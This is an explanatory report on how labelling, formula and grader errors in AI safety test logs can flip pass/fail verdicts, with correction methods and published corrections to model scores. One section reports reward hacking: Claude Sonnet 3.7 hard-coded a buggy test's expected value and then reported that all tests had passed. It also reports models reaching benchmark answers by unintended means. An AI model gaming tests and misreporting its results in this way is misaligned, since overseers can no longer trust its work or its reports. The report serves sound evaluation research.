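Suppose the company tests a new version of its chatbot with 200 prompts and keeps its old rule that the chatbot fails if 5 percent or more of its answers are harmful. The trials are in rows 2 to 201 of the spreadsheet, below a row of headings. The chatbot gives 12 harmful answers, and the grader recognises all of them. The true rate is 6 percent, which is a fail.

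The labels are in column C, and the employee calculates the score with the formula =COUNTIF(C2:C181,"harmful")/200. The first part counts the cells in rows 2 to 181 that contain exactly the word "harmful". One harmful label in those rows has a space after it, so the formula skips it. The formula also stops 20 rows too early, and two of the last 20 answers are harmful. It therefore counts nine harmful answers, and the chatbot passes with a score of 4.5 percent.

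| Errors in the spreadsheet | Harmful answers counted | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6.0% | Fail |
| Stray space only | 11 | 5.5% | Fail |
| Short range only | 10 | 5.0% | Fail |
| Both | 9 | 4.5% | Pass |

If the employee had fixed just one of the errors, the verdict would have been right, but the score would still have been wrong. A control total would have exposed both errors, because the formula's range contains only 179 correctly typed labels for 200 trials.

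The typed 200 also helps turn the fail into a pass, although it is the correct number of trials. If the formula had counted the filled cells in rows 2 to 181 instead, it would have divided nine by 180, which is 5 percent and a fail. Counting cells keeps the score roughly right when the range is too short, because the formula leaves out trials as well as harmful answers. When the total is fixed at 200, a short range reduces only the count of harmful answers, which makes the score too low.

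### Distance from the threshold

The company's chatbot fails if it gives ten or more harmful answers. If it gives 12, three have to go missing from the log to produce a false pass, but if it gives exactly ten, one missing answer is enough. The table shows how quickly the risk of a false pass falls as the true count rises above ten. Its figures are based on a 5 percent chance of each harmful answer going missing, with independent losses and no safe answers labeled harmful. Five percent is the top of the range that Panko gives for errors in simple tasks, and applying it to labels is an inference.

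| True number of harmful answers | Losses needed for a false pass | Chance of a false pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 40% |
| 11 | 2 | 10% |
| 12 | 3 | 2% |
| 15 | 6 | under 0.01% |

These chances are underestimates for logs with formula errors, because one formula error can lose several answers at once. In the worked example, the formula's range was too short and left out two of the three answers.

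Rankings also have a threshold, where two models' scores are equal. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the leading models' scores can be very close. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing 0.003 percent of the votes, or three in every 100,000, could change which model came first. They searched for the most influential votes, so losing the same number at random would be much less likely to change the leader. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts, were notably harder to change this way.

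### From the true rate to the recorded rate

Logs can also gain harmful answers that never occurred. Call the true failure rate *p* and the recorded rate *q*. Let *b* be the share of failures that the log records as passes (misses), and *a* the share of passes that it records as failures (false alarms). The recorded failures are the true failures that the log didn't miss, plus the false alarms:

*q* = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

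Suppose the true rate of harmful answers (*p*) is 1 percent, the share of safe answers recorded as harmful (*a*) is 1 percent, and the share of harmful answers recorded as safe (*b*) is 5 percent. In 10,000 trials, the log records 95 of the 100 harmful answers correctly and 99 of the 9,900 safe answers as harmful. The recorded rate (*q*) is therefore 194 in 10,000, or 1.94 percent, nearly double the true rate. More than half of the answers recorded as harmful are safe, even though harmful answers were five times as likely as safe ones to be mislabeled.

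False alarms are the more common error here because there are many more safe answers to mislabel. At a true rate of 5 percent, there are 19 safe answers for every harmful one, so the recorded rate falls below the true rate only if *b*, the share of harmful answers recorded as safe, is more than 19 times *a*, the share of safe answers recorded as harmful. If graders are equally likely to hit the wrong key on safe and harmful answers, their mistakes are more likely to cause a false fail than a false pass.

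Systematic false passes near a 5 percent threshold therefore occur only when errors run almost entirely in one direction. In the worked example, the log missed three of 12 harmful answers, so *b* was 25 percent, while *a* was zero. When the total is fixed, a formula that skips rows or misspelled labels can lower the count of harmful answers but can't raise it. The same is true of a column that someone filled with "safe" in advance.

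The same equation applies when a grader mislabels answers, though which error is more common varies between studies. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, checked 400 labels from an AI grader and found 33 unsafe answers labelled safe and 15 safe answers labelled unsafe. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a method for making audio models refuse harmful requests, compared human labels with an AI grader's on 500 answers and found 43 safe answers labelled unsafe and three unsafe answers labelled safe. All 43 were refusals that went on to discuss the topic harmlessly, much like the refusals that Failure-First's keyword grader mislabelled.

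*UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that graders working on the same task erred in different directions. The model Fanar made about 14 misses for every false alarm with one prompt and about 20 with another, while a different model produced more false alarms than misses throughout. A tester therefore can't assume that an unchecked grader errs on the safe side.

### Rare failures and strict limits

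Some rules allow a fixed number of failures. If a rule allows at most two and three occur, failing to record just one produces a false pass. If each failure has a 5 percent chance of going unrecorded, the errors are independent, and there are no false alarms, the chance of recording all three is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent. The chance of a false pass is therefore about 14 percent.

If the test has 200 trials and each safe answer has a 1 percent chance of being labeled harmful, the chance of a false pass drops to about 2 percent. This is because false alarms usually replace the lost failure in the count. But a chatbot that gave no harmful answers would fail about 32 percent of the time. Under a strict limit, a few wrong labels can change the result in either direction because the rule depends on so few failures.

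Manufacturers have long used such rules to accept or reject batches of goods. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) applies the approach to labelled data and describes the trade-off between the risk of rejecting a good batch and the risk of accepting a bad one. *Design of generalized fuzzy multiple deferred state (GFMDS) sampling plan for attributes* (2023) points out that the usual calculations assume inspectors make no mistakes. In its example, allowing for inspection errors of 1 and 8 percent reduced the number of accepted batches.

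*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, sets an even stricter limit for its top grade, allowing no more than 0.1 percent of a model's answers to violate the rules. If the grader had a false-alarm rate of just 1 percent, a perfectly safe model would score ten times the limit. MLCommons designed its grader to miss as few violations as possible, which leads to many false alarms, and considers grader error the largest source of uncertainty it has observed. The resulting margin of error can span several grades. Some of the error cancels out in the lower grades, because they compare a model with reference models that went through the same grader, but not in the top grade, which is an absolute limit.

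### Correcting the recorded rate

If a tester knows *a* and *b*, the equation can be turned around to estimate the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical tests in 1978:

*p* = (*q* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

In the earlier example, this gives (1.94% − 1%) / 0.94, which is the true rate of 1 percent.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimator to correct the rate of positive HIV tests among pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve of 225 rapid tests were positive, or 5.3 percent. A separate study had compared the rapid test with a more reliable one and found that it missed 13 of 221 infections and gave one false alarm among 32 uninfected people. The corrected rate is 2.4 percent, but its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is 3.7 percentage points, largely because the false-alarm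 rate comes from only 32 people.

The article also contains a copying error. Its table lists 13 missed infections, but the printed calculation has 31. The printed result, 0.941, is correct only for 13, so the error did not affect the estimate.

The correction fails if *a* and *b* add up to 1, because it then divides by zero. In that case, a harmful answer is just as likely as a safe one to be labeled harmful, so the labels carry no information. If the sum is close to 1, the correction divides by a small number and greatly magnifies any uncertainty.

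Correcting a recorded rate for grading errors can also give an impossible result, because the corrected rate is negative whenever the recorded rate is lower than the assumed false-alarm rate. This can happen by chance in a small sample or because the assumed error rates are wrong. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI grader to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. The grader's false-alarm rate was 3.2 percent, and the researchers set the corrected rate to zero whenever the recorded rate was below that. A zero produced this way doesn't mean that there were no similar pairs. The 3.2 percent was itself estimated from three mistakes in 94 pairs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1 to 9 percent.

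The correction also can't recover failures from a log that shows none. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that took orders for a coffee brand. Its automatic quality check failed none of 100 conversations, but a human review of them confirmed 23 defects. Recording was part of the problem. In a set of 220 conversations, the AI grader had noted a suspected fault in 125, but the software that issued the verdicts never used the grader's notes or scores. It failed a conversation only for technical breakdowns or violations of fixed rules. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a check catches about a fifth of problems, a recorded failure rate of 10 percent could mean a true rate of 29 to 56 percent. They present this only as an illustration, because they didn't measure the false-alarm rate.

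Even error rates measured accurately on one test may not apply to another. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared AI graders' labels with people's labels for 120 simulated customer service conversations. The strongest grader failed 11 of the 55 conversations that people had judged fully correct when its prompt left out the company's policy document, and 40 when the prompt included it. Using error rates measured with one prompt to correct results from the other would therefore have given a badly wrong answer.

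A tester who hasn't measured the error rates can still try a range of plausible ones, as Edwards and colleagues suggest. Assuming no false alarms, the company's 4.5 percent is a true pass only if the log missed fewer than one in ten harmful answers. The employee may not know how many harmful answers the log missed, but can judge whether one in ten is believable.

Another approach adjusts the threshold instead of the score. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into the matching limit on the recorded rate, using the same equation. If *a* is 1 percent and *b* is 5 percent, a true rate of 5 percent corresponds to a recorded rate of 5.7 percent. The method then lowers this limit to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the error rates. For example, the company might check 20 harmful and 100 safe answers by hand and find one wrong label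 in each group. To have only about a 5 percent risk of passing a chatbot that should fail, it could then accept at most five answers recorded as harmful out of 200. This figure is rough because the method uses an approximation that works better with larger counts.

These corrections are for errors that a tester can't find one by one, such as occasional wrong labels in thousands of rows. A tester who discovers that a formula stops at row 181 can extend it instead.

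### Why more trials don't help

Random errors vary unpredictably from one test to the next, while systematic errors shift results in the same direction each time. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, a larger study reduces random errors, but systematic errors would remain even in an infinitely large one.

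For example, suppose a chatbot passes if its recorded failure rate is below 5 percent. Its true rate is 6 percent, but the company's written definition of "harmful" excludes dangerous advice that comes with a warning. If a quarter of the harmful answers include a warning, the recorded rate will average about 4.5 percent. With 200 trials, the chatbot has roughly a 60 percent chance of passing. With 20,000 trials, the chance of a false pass rises to over 99.9 percent, because the recorded rate varies much less by luck and almost always stays below the limit.

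The error from a faulty formula can grow as the log gets longer. If the employee extends the test to 2,000 trials and updates the typed total but not the range, the formula still covers only 180 rows. At a true rate of 6 percent, it will count about 11 harmful answers and give a rate of around 0.5 percent.

Even random typing errors don't necessarily cancel out. If there are 99 safe answers for every harmful one, they will create far more false alarms than misses. More trials bring the recorded rate closer to *q*, not to *p*.

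Repeating the grading doesn't reveal a systematic error either. Im also had an AI grader judge 2,160 conversations twice, and it gave the same verdict 98.2 percent of the time. But the benchmark's own scoring checks whether the agent left the database in the correct state, and the grader agreed with that scoring on only 56.2 percent of conversations. The benchmark failed 1,007 conversations (46.6 percent), while the grader failed 95 (4.4 percent). The grader's results would be a pass under the company's 5 percent rule.

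Im compared both the grader's results and the benchmark's scoring with the human labels, because the benchmark could have been at fault. The grader had wrongly passed an estimated 39.9 percent of all conversations and wrongly failed 1.8 percent. The benchmark's scoring had far fewer errors, and they were more evenly split between wrong passes and wrong fails.

### Comparing models

Suppose the company's old chatbot gave 10 harmful answers and its log is correct, while the new one gave 12 but its log shows only 9. The old chatbot fails with a recorded rate of 5 percent and the new one passes with 4.5 percent, although the old one is safer.

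If both logs had the same values of *a* and *b*, the order would have been right on average. Equal error rates multiply the true difference by 1 − *a* − *b*, which shrinks it but doesn't reverse it unless *a* + *b* exceeds 1. With *a* at 1 percent and *b* at 5 percent, the recorded difference is 94 percent of the true one. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same effect in clinical trials, where equal misclassification in both groups makes a treatment look less effective than it is.

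When the error rates differ between two models, a log can overstate or understate the difference in their failure rates. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) gives an exact formula for this error. A log overstates a model's failure rate by *a*(1 − *p*) − *bp*, where *p* is the true failure rate, *a* is the share of passes recorded as fails, and *b* is the share of fails recorded as passes. The error in the comparison is this amount for one model minus the same amount for the other. A grader can be accurate overall and still distort the comparison if its mistakes are concentrated in one model's answers.

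Crayton compared scoring errors across prompts rather than across models. The study asked six models about things that don't exist, such as invented films, and measured how often they made false claims about them. The automatic scorer had an overall F1 score of 0.916 (a measure that combines misses and false alarms, where 1 is perfect), but its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6 to 33.3 percent depending on the prompt. The samples were small, and the differences between the rates were not statistically significant.

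The scorer's effect on comparisons was clearer. By the scorer's count, expressing confidence in a model's knowledge led to 9.3 percentage points more false claims than a neutral request to reconsider. A separate AI rater, which Crayton used as the reference, put the difference at 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Changing seven of the 600 labels would have erased that smaller difference. In another comparison, the scorer and the rater agreed almost exactly, so a scorer that distorts one result may measure another well. No person labelled the answers, so the reference rater could be wrong too.

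*SARSteer* concludes from its grader's many false alarms that the study, if anything, understates how much the new method improves safety. This conclusion follows if false alarms are at least as common with the method as without it. That is plausible, because the grader mistook cautious refusals for harmful answers and the method encourages refusals, but the overall count of 43 false alarms doesn't show how common they were with and without the method.

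A grader whose errors differ between two models can reverse their ranking. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but an AI grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower than Qwen. The grader could distinguish Qwen's right and wrong answers moderately well but was barely better than chance on Gemma's. The usual 95 percent interval for the difference between the models was entirely on the wrong side of zero, so it did not reveal the problem.

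Correcting both scores with the same error rates made the result less accurate, putting Gemma 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead. A different method, which starts from human labels of each model's own answers, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead about threefold.

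## Do corrected numbers change safety conclusions?

When a developer corrects a published score, readers can check whether the conclusions drawn from the old score still hold. In a few recent cases the correction reversed a conclusion, and in others it made almost no difference.

### A ranking that reversed

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. It had tested both for reward hacking, in which a model finds a shortcut that technically satisfies a task's requirements but defeats its purpose. In one test, Anthropic gave the models programming tasks with no honest solution, for example because a check their code had to pass contained a bug.

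One of these tasks was to write a program that calculates integrals. The right answer to the fourth test was about 0.8427, but the test required 0.152621. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, added code that returned 0.152621 only in that case, then reported that all tests had passed.

Anthropic ran the tasks with a minimal request and again with an added instruction not to write code around particular checks and to say so if a task was unreasonable. An automatic classifier measured how often each model cheated. The table gives the rates without and with the instruction, before and after Anthropic corrected them.

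| Model | Original rates | Reduction | Corrected rates | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 47% → 5% | 9.4 times | 51% → 19% | 2.7 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% → 10% | 4.5 times | 51% → 7% | 7.3 times |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% → 80% | none | 78% → 80% | none |

In the original figures, Opus 4 cheated half as often as Sonnet 4 when told not to, and Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 might be easier to steer with instructions. In the corrected figures, Opus 4 cheated nearly three times as often as Sonnet 4, and the instruction reduced cheating more in Sonnet 4.

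The new rates first appeared on August 5, in Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic had revised the original card in July without fixing these numbers, and corrected them on September 2. But it left the caption under the table unchanged. In the corrected card, Anthropic still writes that Opus 4 did best with the instruction, and that the instruction cut its cheating "by over 9×".

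Anthropic's note on the correction doesn't mention the caption. The conclusion that it is out of date comes from dividing the numbers in the table above it. The addendum supports this reading, because its own caption names Sonnet 4 as the model least prone to reward hacking in every category. (Sonnet 4 actually ties with Opus 4 in two of the six.)

Anthropic attributes the small changes in the rates without the instruction to a larger sample. For the rates with the instruction, it reports "an error in the original number" for Opus 4 but doesn't say what kind. It may have been a recording error, such as mistyping the 5 or copying it from another run, or the classifier may have misjudged the answers. It is also unclear whether the same error explains Sonnet 4's change from 10 to 7 percent. The ranking reverses either way, because Opus 4's corrected rate of 19 percent is worse than both of Sonnet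 4's rates.

The table doesn't give the number of trials. With 100 trials per model, a gap between 19 and 7 percent would probably not be due to chance, but with 30 it easily could be. Opus 4.1, which Anthropic describes as an incremental update of Opus 4, cheated 18 percent of the time with the instruction, which gives the 19 percent figure some support.

The correction does not change Anthropic's broader conclusion that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 cheated far less than Sonnet 3.7, particularly with the instruction. The size of the improvement is less certain. Anthropic writes that reward hacking fell by an average of 67 percent for Opus 4 and 69 percent for Sonnet 4, and averaging the six measures in the original table roughly reproduces both figures. The corrected table gives about 61 percent for Opus 4 and still 69 percent for Sonnet 4, but the 67 percent figure remains in the card.

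The correction also affected what Anthropic could conclude about the next model. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 had the same average rate of reward hacking as Opus 4, and the corrected figures support this, at 18.2 percent for each. With the uncorrected figures, Opus 4 would have averaged 15.2 percent, and Opus 4.1 would have seemed worse. On the impossible tasks with the instruction, cheating would have seemed to rise from 5 to 18 percent. Anthropic may have found the error through a comparison like this, although it doesn't say so.

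Readers who copied the original numbers may never see the corrected ones. *Primers • Claude 4*, a set of online notes about the models, still gives the reduction for Opus 4 as "from 47% to 5%".

### Corrections that changed less

The addendum reports a second error in the same card. Anthropic had tested whether models could design DNA that gets past the screening meant to stop people from ordering dangerous sequences, but reported wrong scores on two of the five criteria. It corrected the scores for all models and still concluded that Opus 4.1 was far from reliably meeting either criterion. The list of changes in the Claude 4 card doesn't include this correction.

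For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic corrected several scores by tiny amounts:

| Test | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | 70.7% | 70.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 53.1% | 53.0% |
| BrowseComp (web research), one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| BrowseComp, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% |

Anthropic gives no cause for the first change. It made the others after an improved detector found answers that the model had reached by cheating or other unintended means. For the single agent on BrowseComp, Anthropic marked three such answers wrong. For the team of agents, it found 11, blocked the leaked solutions and reran those questions. The team still answered eight correctly. If Anthropic had marked all 11 wrong, as it did for the single agent, the score would have dropped by almost 0.9 points instead of 0.24. Even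 the larger drop would hardly have changed anyone's view of the model.

These corrections are small partly because the tests have many questions. Three answers moved the BrowseComp score by 0.24 points, which implies that the test has roughly 1,250 questions. In the company's log of 200 trials, three wrong labels in the same direction would move the score by 1.5 points.

The correction in that list with the most bearing on safety may be the addition of the word "frontier" to the Opus 4.6 card. Anthropic had promised to write sabotage risk reports for all future "frontier models" more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The card at first left out "frontier", which made the promise look broader than it was. The word could determine whether Anthropic owes a report on a cheap model released years later that is more capable than Opus 4.5 but not near the frontier.

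A mistake of middling size comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. It estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model would be expected to complete half the time. METR measures length by how long a skilled person needs. It has models attempt about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

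Here *t* is the task length, *h* is the time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50 percent.

METR's program also used regularisation, a common technique that in this case penalised large values of β, and this made every curve slightly too flat. A strong model completes most of the tasks, so its curve drops to 50 percent only among the longest ones, where there are few results to constrain the curve. A flatter curve reaches 50 percent at a longer task length, which makes the model's time horizon too long. For weak models, the penalty tended to make the time horizon too short. The mistake must therefore have made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

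METR corrected the mistake on March 3, 2026, according to the list of updates in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. METR found that other reasonable choices can change the estimates as much or more. Using a different type of curve can lower them by up to 35 percent, and leaving out publicly available tasks cuts the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to about seven. METR's published margins of error often extend to half and double the estimate, so the mistake was small compared with the uncertainty METR had already reported.

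The correction could still have changed a conclusion based on a strict cut-off. Suppose a company requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above ten hours. A model recorded at 12 hours would need them, but a 20 percent correction would lower its time horizon to 9.6 hours, and the requirement would no longer apply. However, a strict ten-hour cut-off would be a poor choice when the margins of error are this wide.

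### Scores that kept changing after a launch

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Several scores in the announcement changed over the next day, some more than once. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through archived copies of the page. The last column of the table comes from a later copy of the announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

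| Score | 2:23 p.m. | About 5:20 p.m. | September 4 | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Recent software exploits, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Advanced mathematics, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% | 87.8% |

Astra had a lower hallucination rate (how often a model makes things up) than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, in every version, but the size of its lead varied. Sol's rate was 2.9 times Astra's in the first version and 4.7 times in the second. In mathematics, Astra's lead over Anthropic's Fable 5.1 grew from about ten points to about 20, then shrank back to ten.

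OpenAI told Forlini that most scores vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. It said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. It was considering restoring Sol's lower score on software exploits because the higher one came from a setting that customers couldn't use. Different research teams calculate the scores and pass them to a central team, so numbers from different settings can end up side by side.

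Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the best score. They pointed out that this is quick and helps with marketing. They also complained that the model's system card gives hardly any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the late changes, because the model and the test settings often change until the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a score.

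The changes alone don't show who is right. Some made Astra look better, but the most favorable didn't last, and OpenAI also raised two Anthropic models' scores on a health test, by 1.5 and 1.9 points. A company could have made these changes by choosing the best of several runs or by hastily fixing mistakes. Without a note explaining each change, readers can't tell which happened.

A difference in test settings had a much larger effect than any of these revisions. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and to the task. Both scores can be accurate, but in a log that recorded the scores and not the harnesses, they would look like a contradiction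 or a typing error.

The revisions probably didn't change OpenAI's main safety judgment about Astra, which was to put it in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity. In the later copy, Astra scores 39 percent on recent software exploits, which is seven times Sol's lower score but only about three and a half times the higher one. However, OpenAI also reported that Astra had a perfect score on an older exploit test, and that experts had seen it break into well-protected browsers when it ran without the usual safeguards. That evidence would have been just as worrying with either score for Sol.

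### Decisions that rest on more than one number

The main objection to worrying about recording errors is that people who make important decisions usually have other evidence, so a wrong number in a spreadsheet need not lead to a wrong decision.

Caulkins, Morrison and Weidemann (2005) interviewed 45 executives, managers and analysts in companies, charities and government for *Spreadsheet Errors and Decision Making*. All but one had come across errors in spreadsheets, and most could describe cases in which errors had led to losses or bad decisions. None of them suggested, however, that bad decisions were nearly as common as spreadsheets with errors.

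Of the 44 people whose views were clear, 25 were strongly concerned about the consequences of errors. Nine of the others didn't use spreadsheets directly for important decisions, so errors couldn't do them much harm. The remaining ten did, but weren't very worried. So 25 of the 35 people who based important decisions on spreadsheets, or 71 percent, were strongly concerned.

Those who were less worried trusted their own judgment. In the study, 96 percent of participants used what the researchers call a "sniff test", a quick look at whether the final figures seem reasonable. Some argued that experienced people notice a wildly wrong result, while a small error either won't change a decision or will do little harm if it does. Others saw a spreadsheet as only one source of information, and a finance executive called quantitative analysis "the first 75% of a decision".

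This view has some support, since the Dartmouth researchers also found that many confirmed errors had no effect on a result. But interviews are weak evidence that errors do no harm, because people can only report the bad decisions they noticed. One analyst discovered a mistake worth several million dollars by "dumb, blind luck" the night of a presentation to the board. A formula pointed to an empty cell, and the result had already passed several informal plausibility checks. A large charity used a faulty worksheet for years, which affected contracts worth about $10 million. The researchers also chose people they expected to be cooperative and thoughtful, so the sample may not be typical.

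Anthropic's release process for the Claude 4 models is a better example of a decision based on many inputs. The company tested several versions of each model for dangerous abilities in weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous work, and counted the highest scores any version reached. One team summarised the findings, another criticised the summary, and outside experts advised before the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided on the safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stricter set because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Reward hacking wasn't among the three areas tested, so the change from 5 to 19 percent probably wouldn't have altered that decision.

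The claim that Opus 4 was easier to steer than Sonnet 4 had much less support, because it depended mainly on two numbers in one column of a table. Anthropic also published transcripts in which Opus 4, when given the instruction, reported the broken integral check instead of working around it. But a model that cheats 19 percent of the time also behaves well in most transcripts, so a few good examples can't distinguish it from one that cheats 5 percent of the time. A company can therefore make a sound release decision and still publish a wrong conclusion about which model to use.

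Using several sources of evidence also helps prevent a wrong decision only if their errors are independent. Suppose a model is unsafe, and each of three tests has a 10 percent chance of passing it because of a recording error. If the errors are independent, the model has a one in 1,000 chance of passing all three. If the same faulty formula processes all three results, the chance could be close to 10 percent. If the tests cover different dangers, two correct results on cybersecurity won't reveal a wrong one on medical advice.

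Even large developers don't always have plenty of usable evidence. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily rule out a higher level of risk from automated AI research. The company therefore relied mainly on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of its employees. Part of the model's system card also discusses the integrity of evaluations under time pressure. Impressions and surveys can catch things that a benchmark misses, but people still have to record and summarise them, and can make errors in doing so.

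### When one log makes the decision

The company with the 200-trial log has no second team and no outside experts. Under its rule, a result of 4.5 percent means it launches, so the figure in the spreadsheet in effect determines the decision. Caulkins and colleagues heard of similar cases outside AI. In one, someone at a health insurer changed the units for pills in a database but not in the spreadsheet that used it, and the system automatically paid out too much without anyone having to check the figures first.

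At least eight interviewees described important spreadsheets that got less checking than ordinary ones. Executives did one-off analyses on their own, confidential work went to very few people, and urgent decisions left no time for a review. An ad hoc safety test can easily have all of these problems, because it is a one-off by definition, the product may be secret, and the launch may be imminent. The interviews long predate chatbots, so applying them to model testing is an inference, but the pressures are much the same.

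A small recording error may do little damage even when it produces a false pass. For example, a company might accept at most nine harmful answers in 200 trials. If a chatbot gives ten and passes because one label was lost, the company launches a product that is only slightly worse than one it would have accepted.

This reasoning holds only if the number of harmful answers is all that matters. A correct log of trial 118 would have given the company a reason to fix the dangerous advice about medicines, whatever the total. The reasoning also doesn't cover large errors that produce believable results. In the longer test, the company's faulty formula turned a true rate of 6 percent into 0.5 percent, which would have seemed plausible to anyone who gave it a quick check.

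A small team's choice of model can also depend on a single number from someone else's log. A team choosing a coding model in June 2025, for example, might have accepted only one that gamed fewer than 10 percent of impossible tasks when told not to. In Anthropic's original table, Opus 4 passed with 5 percent and Sonnet 4 failed with 10. In the corrected table, Opus 4 fails with 19 percent and Sonnet 4 passes with 7. The team would have chosen the wrong model by its own rule, through no mistake of its own, and would have found out only by checking the card again months later.

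Some small teams can get more evidence than a single log provides by releasing a chatbot to a few customers first and reading the conversations. This turns one decision into several smaller ones. Caulkins and colleagues found that many decisions in organisations work like this, with managers adjusting their commitment over time. A gradual launch helps most with failures that are common and easy to notice. If one in 20 risky questions gets a harmful answer but customers rarely ask risky questions, a short trial may not produce any harmful answers.

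Small teams are also less likely to discover a mistake by repeating their work. Anthropic had a reason to look at the Opus 4 results again because it needed to compare them with those for Opus 4.1, and METR recalculates its estimates as it adds new models. A team that tests a chatbot only once has no later result to compare with the first. In the interviews, a common response to finding an error was to fix it and do nothing else, and only 40 percent of respondents went on to look for related errors.

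## Which simple checks have been shown to reduce recording errors?

A team that tests a chatbot only once can still check its log before acting on it. Researchers have compared a few kinds of check in experiments that randomly assigned people to different methods. Other checks are justified by arithmetic, and much popular advice is based only on experience. No experiment appears to have used logs of language model tests, so applying these findings to the company's spreadsheet is an inference.

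### Typing the data twice

Double entry has the best evidence. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three ways of entering 30 data sheets. One group typed everything once. Another did the same and then compared the entries with the sheets by eye (visual checking). The third typed everything twice and corrected the mismatches (double entry).

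Visual checking left about 30 times as many errors as double entry, and it was not significantly better than typing the data once without checking. Because of these errors, two-thirds of the students who checked by eye got a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a common measure of a questionnaire's reliability. Some values were off by more than 0.40, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1.

Hensley, Grob and Barchard (2011) also assigned people to methods at random in *Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking*. Visual checking left 14 times as many errors in the data. Double entry and reading the entries aloud both removed significantly more errors than visual checking.

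The results for reading aloud were less encouraging in a larger experiment with 412 students. Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, planted errors in the data from 20 sheets and asked the students to find and correct them. Double entry was again clearly the most accurate method. Reading aloud alone was faster but less accurate, and it beat visual checking for only one type of data.

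Whenever students using double entry left an error, they had made the two versions match each other rather than match the original sheet, which sometimes introduced new errors. Barchard and colleagues suggest that a new person might resolve the mismatches better.

Agreement between two versions doesn't prove that both are right. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports a final error rate of zero at all four sites of a medical study, after a supervisor corrected the differences between two entries. The zero means that no known mismatches remained. If both typists had misread a number in the same way, nobody would have noticed.

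The main drawback of double entry is the extra time it takes. In experiments of this kind, it took students about 30 percent longer than visual checking and nearly 60 percent longer than typing once. For the company, it would mean typing another 200 one-word labels, which is a small job compared with reading 200 answers.

The benefit may be smaller outside these experiments. At the clinical error rates that Garza and colleagues pooled, double entry would prevent only about 0.3 wrong labels in a log of 200. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because few of those rates come from controlled studies. Still, experienced staff working from clear forms plausibly make few errors for a second entry to catch.

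Double entry in this sense also needs an original to copy from, so it suits a tester who writes labels on paper and types them up later. If the tester types each label while reading the answer, there is no original, and someone has to reread the answers to check the labels.

### Having a second person read the answers

Researchers writing systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies, record facts from each article, and two people usually share the work. *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019) compared ways of sharing this work, using 26 pairs of readers. In one method, the first person recorded the data and the second checked them. In another, both recorded the data independently and then resolved any discrepancies.

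The two methods had similar error rates, 16 percent of items after checking and 15 percent after independent work, but the trial's estimates imply that independent work took about 66 minutes longer per article. A third method, in which software linked each recorded item to its place in the article, had an error rate of 17 percent.

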